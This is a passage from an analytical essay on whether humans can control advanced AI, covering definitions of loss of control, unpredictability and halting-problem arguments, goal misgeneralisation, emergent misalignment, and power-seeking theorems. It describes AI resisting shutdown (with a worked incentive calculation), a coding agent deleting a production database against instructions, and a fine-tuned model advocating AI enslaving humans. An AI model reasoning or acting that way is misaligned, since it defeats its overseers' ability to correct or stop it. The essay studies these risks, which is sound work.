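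Both can be right, because they use the word "alignment" differently. For Uuk and colleagues, an aligned system reliably does what its developers want, including stopping when they want it to stop. Li and colleagues mean the results of present training methods, which make good behaviour more likely but don't guarantee that a system will obey an order to stop. Even perfect alignment with a developer's wishes would not give control to anyone else, such as users or a government.

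Containment restricts what a system can reach. Yampolskiy treats it as a form of capability control, along with shut-off mechanisms and trip wires, and contrasts these with attempts to build a system with no motivation to cause harm. Containment can limit damage, but it doesn't let people direct what the system does inside the boundary.

Influence falls short of control when people can't rely on its effects. Some social theorists deny that anyone can control a complex system such as politics from outside, because they think outsiders can only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands such a system well enough to steer it reliably towards a goal does control it, though imperfectly. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. But the line between influence and control then depends on how much reliability a situation demands, and a power station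 might demand more than a flock of sheep.

An agent that always obeys an order to stop is not under control if it can persuade its operator not to give the order. In 1970, Good described a similar danger.

### Three test cases

The definitions give different answers in three imaginary cases.

| Case | Aguirre | Yampolskiy | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent system ignores orders | No control | Delegated: the AI is in control | No control |
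| Nobody can read an obedient system's plans | No meaningful control | Control | Control, if people can judge the results |
| An institution no longer works without its software | Control, if the software meets all five requirements | Control, if the software follows commands | Control only of goals that the software can serve |

In the first case, a system runs a city's heating better than any person could but ignores every instruction. The residents would get warm homes whatever they did. If they voted for cooler homes and lower bills, nothing would change. They might still seem to meet Chin and colleagues' definition, because they want warm homes and reliably get them, but they are well off only as long as the system's judgement stays good and they keep wanting what it provides.

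The definitions give different answers in the second case. Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a new AGI that is loyally committed to carrying out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week. The AGI still has to make most decisions alone, so the fern has hardly any control even though the AGI obeys it. People are sometimes in a similar position with experts. Few patients can follow a surgeon's plan, but they can ask another surgeon, refuse the operation or, if they have it, see whether they recover. An obedient system whose plans people can't understand is therefore easier to control when they can judge its results and reverse its mistakes. If the harm would appear only years later, or couldn't be undone, they need to understand the plan before the system carries it out.

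The third case is a benefits office that has thrown away its paper files and let go of everyone who knew the rules. The remaining staff can get explanations from the software, change its goals and shut it down on command, so it could satisfy all of Aguirre's requirements. But nobody would dare shut it down, because thousands of people would go unpaid. Chin and colleagues' definition fits this case better, because the office can no longer achieve any goal that involves working without the software. The office has lost control of its own work, although the software is neither hostile nor misaligned. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry that the same thing could happen to whole societies.

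### Degrees and kinds of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ partly over whether people can regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report*. The Code refers to risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the international report's definition, loss of control occurs only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

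Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The Code's definition could cover this, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the international report's would not, because regaining control was simple. A US Senate bill is broader than either. It lists a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, could include an ordinary software bug.

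Stix and colleagues classify events by severity and persistence instead of choosing one threshold. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, even if the damage already done can't be repaired. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is maximally severe and permanent.

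Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what other researchers meant by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, which they used as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, based on the losses at which a US government assessment counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. All 12 scenarios exceeded that limit. The least costly came to about $30 billion, and four ended in human extinction. The concrete scenarios therefore provide little guidance on small failures, the kind that has already happened.

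The economic proxy also removes much of the benefit of having two dimensions. Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate for both the severity and persistence of each scenario, so readers cannot use their graph to distinguish a short disaster from a milder problem that lasts for decades. They acknowledge that the proxy may not be ideal and invite others to improve it. The benefits office would be hard to place in their scheme, since its dependence on software could last for years without causing much harm on any one day.

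The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguished active from passive loss of control. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, active loss of control occurs when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, whether or not someone designed them to. Passive loss of control occurs when competition or trust in AI leads people to hand over important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively.

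If people tried to take back control after an active loss, the system's own behaviour would get in the way. After a passive loss, the software might comply, but people would have to manage without it, despite having lost their own skills and facing competitors who still used theirs. A corrigible system would help with active loss of control but do little for an office with no trained staff. The two kinds can also occur together, because a system that later resists correction would still have the authority people had handed over for convenience. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction alone, without misaligned goals, could cause loss of control if the system had enough capability, resources and permissions.

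### Loss of control below superintelligence

Researchers disagree about how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control. Some link the risk to superintelligence, while Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts and journals swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and fake submissions, respectively. In Ashby's terms, the number of disturbances grows while the courts and journals have no more responses than before. The fakes need only be cheap to make, plentiful and good enough to take up someone's time.

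They also cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. In their view, control comes in degrees and applies to particular goals, so the airline lost control of some discounts without losing control of its business. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the airline did not lose control, because it could take the chatbot offline. These examples are good evidence that people can lose control to unimpressive AI in a partial, recoverable way, but much weaker evidence that they can lose it irreversibly, because people still had ways to respond in each case.

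### Whether control is always good

Most people in the debate assume that control is good and losing it is bad, but the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. As Chin and colleagues describe his argument, control can be direct or indirect and more or less robust, and its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case. Some kinds of control over AI might therefore also be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

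The comparison with slavery applies only if an AI system has interests that control could harm. Even if it has none, there are practical reasons to limit control. Yampolskiy notes that people can give contradictory or malicious orders, so a system completely under human control may still be unsafe. Detailed control can also make larger goals harder to achieve. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this the control paradox, and Chin and colleagues illustrate it with managers who restrict knowledge workers so tightly that the workers can't find the best solution to a complex problem. Limited control in Vacek's sense could avoid this problem if people left the details of a task to the system but kept the ability to change its goals and shut it down.

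## Can a more capable system be predicted?

If people leave the details of a task to a system, some of its steps will surprise them. Whether this threatens their control depends on what they need to predict, which could be the system's exact actions, its goals, the outcome, or whether it will stay within some limit. The best-known arguments that nobody can predict a more capable system are about its exact actions, and they apply much less to the other three.

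| What someone might predict | A strong chess engine playing a beginner | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | The beginner can't name its next move | Playing about as well as the engine, or having a copy to run |
| Outcome | It will win | Knowing that it is much stronger and is trying to win |
| Staying within a limit | It will not knock over the board | Knowing what the program can affect |
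| Goals | It aims for checkmate | Knowing how its programmers made it choose moves |

### Surprising moves, predictable results

Vinge encountered this problem when writing fiction. He once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told Vinge that he couldn't write it and nor could anyone else. Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". An author would have to be as clever as a cleverer character to work out everything that character would do.

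Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

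The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on this kind of prediction. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player can expect about nine points from ten games. With a gap of 800 points, E is about 0.99. The formula uses only ratings, which come from past results, and no information about how anyone plays. As the gap grows, the weaker player can predict the winner more reliably, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess.

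Someone can be sure of the result of a game without being sure of any move in it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before every turn, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, he has probably missed something and his position is worse than he believed. His forecast of the result depends on knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves because they lead to a win, which the move probabilities leave out.

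This kind of surprise differs from randomness. Aguirre points out that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, because the outputs are partly random. Testers can measure that variation by running the same input many times. But repetition would not help the amateur much against Deep Blue, because he lacks the skill to see why its moves are good.

### Why the goal has to be known

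The Elo formula predicts the results of chess games because players try to win. If a programmer reversed a strong engine's scoring, so that it preferred the positions it had previously avoided, the engine would lose to almost anyone, even though its old rating would predict wins. The better it was at finding the moves it preferred, the more reliably it would lose.

The same dependence appears outside games. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. A kidnapper could plan just as well and know the city equally well, and the turns would be just as hard to predict. To predict where he will end up, the passenger also has to know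 the driver's aim.

Even a system without superhuman ability can have a predictable outcome and unpredictable actions. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner knows what the temperature will be but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on things that are hard to predict, such as the weather and the number of guests. Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict because it plays so well, but in both cases someone who knows the goal can predict the outcome without predicting the intermediate steps.

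*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the point from chess to the real world. The smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. That second prediction is reassuring only to people who know what the outcome is. Deep Blue's programmers knew because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. Developers of modern AI systems train them instead of writing such a rule, and Aguirre warns that a trained system may form goals that are only very indirectly related to its training objective.

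The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), suggested a way to forecast what the first superintelligence will do with the world. He reasoned that people will create it, so they should be able to influence its values. One could therefore list the values that its likely creators hold and ask what a very powerful system would do with each. This works only if the creators can reliably give a system the values they intend.

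### Predicting limits

People can sometimes predict that a system will stay within a limit without knowing its goal or understanding its strategy. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice only needs to know what the program is connected to. In very simple domains, people can even predict a perfect player. Someone who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can always draw against a perfect player, because humans can play the game perfectly.

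The laws of nature also limit what a system can do. People understand the relevant physics well enough to predict that presumably no system, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These limits are reliable but often too loose to be of much use, since a great deal of harm is physically possible. People may also understand a domain too poorly to predict what a system could do in it. Yudkowsky compares people today with someone in the eleventh century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner. That person could follow a plan to cool a house with river water but would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they don't know the physics behind it. Human psychology may be a similarly poorly understood domain. People do not know all the ways one person can influence another, so they cannot set a firm limit on what a very persuasive system could achieve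 by talking.

An agent with authority over email, money and computer code can affect the world in far more ways than a chess program can. Predictions about its limits depend mostly on its permissions and what it could do with them. Operators know the permissions but may not know what the agent could do with them.

### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Yampolskiy turns Vinge's observation into a proof by contradiction:

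1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. The supposition is therefore false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument rules out predicting every decision a more capable system makes, but not predicting most of them or any particular one. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The subtitle of the journal version, *Unpredictability of AI*, accordingly refers to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy agrees that statistical predictions can still be better than random and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

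The second and third premises also leave out tools. Someone with a copy of a chess engine, running with the same settings and random numbers, can predict all its moves without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is making the prediction, not the person. That would keep the proof valid but make it less relevant to control, since an operator needs a forecast but doesn't have to produce it unaided. In practice, though, the copy must receive the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange in chess but much harder for an agent whose inputs depend on what customers, websites and other agents will do later.

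*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a version of the proof that applies to gradual progress as well as to superintelligence. An intelligent agent needs a good model of its environment, and a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict the more intelligent agent's behaviour, the weaker agent would have to reproduce a model more accurate than its own, which is a contradiction. This explains why prediction should get harder as systems improve. But a model that is worse overall can still be good enough for some predictions, or even more accurate in some areas. A passenger who knows a city far less well than the driver can still predict that the driver will stop at a red light.

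Neither proof mentions control. Yampolskiy makes the connection afterwards, concluding that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion also assumes that people can be completely safe from a system only if they can predict its every action. The same assumption would rule out safely employing an expert, because an employer can't predict everything an expert will do.

When a large ship enters an unfamiliar port, the captain usually takes on a local pilot who knows the currents and sandbanks. The captain can't predict the pilot's next order to the helm, and would hardly need a pilot otherwise. But the captain knows which berth they are heading for, can read the depth under the keel and, in most ports, may take back command if the pilot seems drunk or lost. The captain has a good forecast of the outcome and of the limits, and can correct the pilot if the forecast proves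 wrong. That is enough for control in the ordinary sense, so the premise that control requires predicting each action is false as a general rule.

It becomes more plausible as the difference in ability grows. The captain is also a sailor, so he will recognise most disastrous orders in time. The pilot has reason to be careful, because he is aboard the ship and could lose his licence. Clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff had no such protection. Like the captain, they couldn't predict the expert's individual decisions. The results Madoff reported looked dependable for years, but he was not investing their money. They were wrong about his goal and could not see enough of his work to find out. Everyone might be in the same position with a superintelligence, since people might not recognise a harmful action as harmful until it was too late to undo.

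Tobias Baumann, one of the optimists whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that developers have an advantage over employers of human experts because they can set an artificial agent's internal structure and goals as they like. For trained systems, this is truer of the structure than of the goals. By contrast, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* argues that if people stop trying to predict what a system does and rely on having predicted its goal, they are giving up control and must be extremely confident that the goal is right. The example of the pilot suggests that this is too strong when people can still see results and intervene, but it fairly describes cases in which they can't.

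### Whether complete control is impossible

In his 2022 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control. He uses the example of a self-driving car, where he says each of four types of control gives up some safety or some control. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

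He also offers a paradox to show that even literal obedience is incomplete. If a system is ordered to disobey and it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This does show that no system can follow every order people can put into words. But the same is true of a soldier or a dog, and nobody concludes that they are beyond control. A person who gives a self-contradictory order loses nothing when the system fails to carry it out. The paradox has no bearing on whether a system will reliably stop when told to.

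Much of the remaining disagreement is about what standard of safety to require. Yampolskiy requires certainty, arguing that there is no partial safety when human existence is at stake. This argument has some force because small risks accumulate. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 63% chance of causing one within a century (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). If the yearly chance is one in a million, however, the risk over a century is about 0.01%. These two risks call for very different decisions, and a proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't help anyone tell which one they face.

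Yampolskiy also places the burden of proof on the optimists. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown the control problem can be solved. He includes a reply from Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist himself, that calling safe superintelligence impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample would refute it. Without a proof on either side, the question remains open. That is a reason for caution in building such systems, since a wrong guess might be irreversible, but it is not evidence that control is impossible.

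### The halting problem

A different impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation and doesn't depend on intelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no program can decide, for every other program, whether running it would harm people.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and determines, in a finite time, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this is impossible. If someone had such a procedure, they could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

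Alfonseca and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker called Harm can always determine whether a program R, given input D, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the world. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that certainly harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
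4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I.
5. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct. It even assumes that the checker has information that nobody has, such as an exact definition of harm and a full description of the state of the world. To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and may receive any input. They define containment as a strategy that prevents the machine from acting when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, and they conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

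Steps 2 to 5 don't depend on harm. If HaltHarm printed a full stop at the end instead of hurting someone, the same reasoning would show that no checker can always determine whether a program prints a full stop. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published the general theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues add that the theorem also rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent. The result also applies to phone apps, and they acknowledge that people use their phones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war.

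### What the theorem leaves open

The main objection is that nobody needs to check every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares the theorem with a similar one about mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

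Choosing one program isn't enough if that program will run whatever code it receives as input. A question about its inputs is then a question about all programs, and the impossibility returns. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore need their assumption about simulation, which CSER disputes. Engineers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary code, and even a very capable system would have little need to run it, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose which calculations to do, and their reasons make them partly predictable.

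Another objection is that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input or randomness, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will then repeat itself forever. Running any program on it for that long would therefore show whether the program halts. The strict impossibility does not hold for real machines, but this method is impractical because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

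Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. Each has a small number of "states", or internal settings. When the paper was written, the best known five-state program wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had been unable to determine whether about 40 other five-state programs ever stop. An online collaboration settled all the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that no five-state program that stops writes more symbols than the known one. So people were able to decide every case of a given size, even though the general problem is undecidable. But five-state programs took decades, and mathematicians already knew of a six-state program that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

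The theorem also applies only to checkers that must always give the right answer. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people will at best face a small but positive error rate, but they don't distinguish between approving a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one. A checker that may reject harmless programs can avoid ever approving a harmful one. The crudest such checker rejects everything, while a more useful one approves only programs that it can prove safe. Linux does this for small programs that users load into the core of the operating system. It rejects a program unless its checker can establish that the program will finish and will use only permitted memory. Programmers accept this inconvenience and write their code to pass.

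Alfonseca and colleagues think no one could build a superintelligence in such a checkable form. They argue that formal methods work for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but that a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and must take the state of the world as input. CSER thinks engineers can design programs to be more transparent and predictable, though it concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and that this is a great potential source of risk.

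Still, no regulator can have a tool that correctly classifies every AI system from every developer as safe or unsafe. Some systems will get the wrong verdict or none, unless developers have to submit systems that an inspector can check. For present AI, whether a computation halts is rarely the obstacle, because a language model performs a fixed number of operations for each fragment of text, so each step always finishes. Inspectors struggle because nobody designed the model's billions of weights to be readable, and because the effects of its output depend on the outside world.

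Prediction may also be easier at a coarser scale. Stephen Wolfram holds that the only way to learn what some simple programs will do is to run them. But the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found simplified versions of such programs that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail. No one knows whether a similar simplification exists for the behaviour that matters in an AI agent.

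### Unfamiliar situations

A learned system can also surprise people when it is no more capable than they are. Yudkowsky attributes most anecdotes about surprising AI to programs that were less competent than humans but searched among options that people don't usually consider. Another cause of surprise is generalisation, the way a system applies what it learned in training to new situations.

Training determines a system's behaviour only on the training examples. Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The formulas y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit them perfectly, so testing at x = 1, 2 and 3 cannot distinguish them. At x = 10, however, the first gives 10 and the second gives 514. Neural networks usually learn simpler patterns, which is why they generalise as well as they do, but the simplest pattern for a network may not be the one its developers intended.

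In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent still jumped over obstacles competently, so someone forecasting its behaviour would have been right to expect skilful play but wrong to expect it to get the coin. The second forecast would have failed because getting the coin and going right had been the same thing throughout training.

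Even Elo ratings can fail in this way. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three results form a circle that no set of ratings can represent, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. KataGo's rating summarised its results against opponents who played more or less normal Go, so it didn't predict the losses to an opponent who played differently.

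Training can also unexpectedly change what looks like a language model's character. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of the time, it gave answers such as that AI should enslave humans, or offered malicious advice, which the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it to be insecure for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the deceit as well as from the flaws.

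Experts whom the researchers surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, even though GPT-4o was much less capable than they were at most research tasks and they knew what the training data contained. The answers do not prove that the model had acquired a stable malicious goal, since it still answered most of the questions normally. But they show that developers can unintentionally change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training. This matters for prediction because people need to know a system's goals to predict the outcomes it will bring about.

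Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside these models that helped predict which ones would behave this way. They associated the pattern with a "toxic persona". They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. This is progress in prediction, but the researchers knew what to look for because Betley's group had already found the effect by accident.

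## Why an autonomous system could be hard to steer

People need to be able to change a system's goals when they discover that the goals are wrong. There are two independent arguments that they might fail. One is that the system would resist, because correction would get in the way of its goals. The other is that even a system that never resisted could become too fast or too useful for people to supervise. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* makes both arguments, and concludes that differences in speed and complexity would make control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless even if it were perfectly aligned.

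### The resistance argument

The argument that a system would resist has four premises:

1. The system pursues goals over long periods.
2. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with most goals.
4. The system is able enough to succeed when people try to stop it.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this argument to superintelligence in *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and to pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods. People who differ moderately about each of the argument's four premises can differ enormously about the risk. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should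 put the chance that all four are true at about 41% (0.8⁴), while someone who gives each 30% should put it below 1%.

The third premise concerns instrumental subgoals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that advanced AI systems will try to act like the rational agents of economics, who choose whatever they expect to serve their goals best. He infers that they will protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, and that almost all of them will also protect their goals from modification. For example, a machine built to make paperclips would reject a plan to make it produce staples instead, because fewer paperclips would result.

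The machine needs no fear of death for this. Suppose it makes 100 paperclips a day and its operator intends to switch it off. Trying to prevent this is worthwhile for the machine if:

p × V > c

Here V is the number of paperclips the machine would make by staying on, p is the chance that the attempt works and c is the number of paperclips it would lose by trying. If the machine could run for another ten days, V is 1,000. With p at 10% and c at 50, the expected gain from resisting is 100 paperclips, which is more than the 50 it would lose, so it has an incentive to resist. If it had only one more day to run, the expected gain would be ten paperclips and it would have no such incentive. The incentive depends on how long the system would otherwise run, how likely the attempt is to work and how much the system would lose by trying.

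People can affect all of these incentives. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that "criminal systems" might accept law-abiding terms in their own goals to avoid incarceration. A strong enough institution can therefore overcome even the incentive to keep a goal unchanged.

Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It removes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would automatically be kind, but it doesn't show that training will produce bad goals.

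The instrumental convergence thesis also needs more support than the observation that resources are useful. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what "promoting" a goal means. If it means making success more likely, then whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives. A translator who has a dictionary and a quiet room would not finish a novel sooner by robbing a bank, and would risk arrest. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the frightening version of the thesis.

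### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Sceptics such as Yann LeCun have suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are attributing human instincts to them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea that most goals would lead a machine to seek power, without appealing to instincts. It replaces "most goals" with something that can be counted.

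They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state s by:

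POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for starting in s, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

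Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If it can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If it has immediate access to nine states it can stay in, its power is 9/10. Power in this sense means having options, and an agent can have it without dominating anyone.

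The theorem about shutdown also rests on counting. In a simple example, an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of four states. It is switched off in one and running in the other three. An optimal agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, the "off" state gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues had earlier proved that this share was at least half in a similar example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound to three quarters and showed that more symmetry in the environment strengthens the incentive to avoid shutdown. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

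The count is limited as a forecast because developers don't assign rewards in every possible order. Someone who wants a robot to clean a room and then stop will reward stopping. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Shutdown looks unattractive partly because the modeller represents it as one state among many.

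The proofs are also limited to environments with a finite number of states and to optimal agents that can see which state they are in. The shutdown theorem concerns where an agent ends up when it maximizes long-run average reward, so it implies little about an agent whose task ends after a few days. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

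The gap between optimal policies and trained networks is even wider. The 2022 paper extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them from one goal to another. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. It adds that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. Reward adjusts a network's weights during training, and the network may end up with habits that used to earn reward but no aim of getting more. The theorems show that the third premise doesn't depend on human instincts, but they can't establish how likely a particular trained system is to resist.

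### Objections to the resistance argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler challenged the premise about long-term goals, arguing that AI could outperform people in every field as a collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might design a bridge and another check the design for flaws, while people chose which bridge to build. No service would need goals about what happened after it delivered its result, so V in the paperclip formula would be close to zero.

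Drexler's argument shows that superhuman capability doesn't require a single agent with lasting goals, but companies may not build AI as the collection of services he describes. Customers will pay to avoid coordinating hundreds of services themselves, so developers now sell agents that take a loosely defined goal and work on it for hours or days. Several narrow services connected in a loop could also behave like an agent, even if nobody intended to build one. Still, an agent can work on a task for a week without having goals that last beyond that week.

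Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the premise about unintended goals. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argue that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over another person, because developers can read and change every weight, choose all the training data and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. In a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, training would make such plotting less likely, because the parts of the network used for it could do something more useful. A human brain, by contrast, may keep a secret desire for years. In a comment on a critical essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose says the case should hold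 for any system whose developers adjust its internal workings directly, even if it doesn't resemble a language model.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a network's weights is far from understanding what goes on inside it. *Some quick thoughts* argues that developers don't know how to specify a goal that would be safe for a superhuman system to pursue, and that training might instead produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with the intended goal. The video-game agent that ran past its coin is a small example. Its developers had complete access to its weights, but running to the right never lowered its score in training, so gradient descent did not remove that habit.

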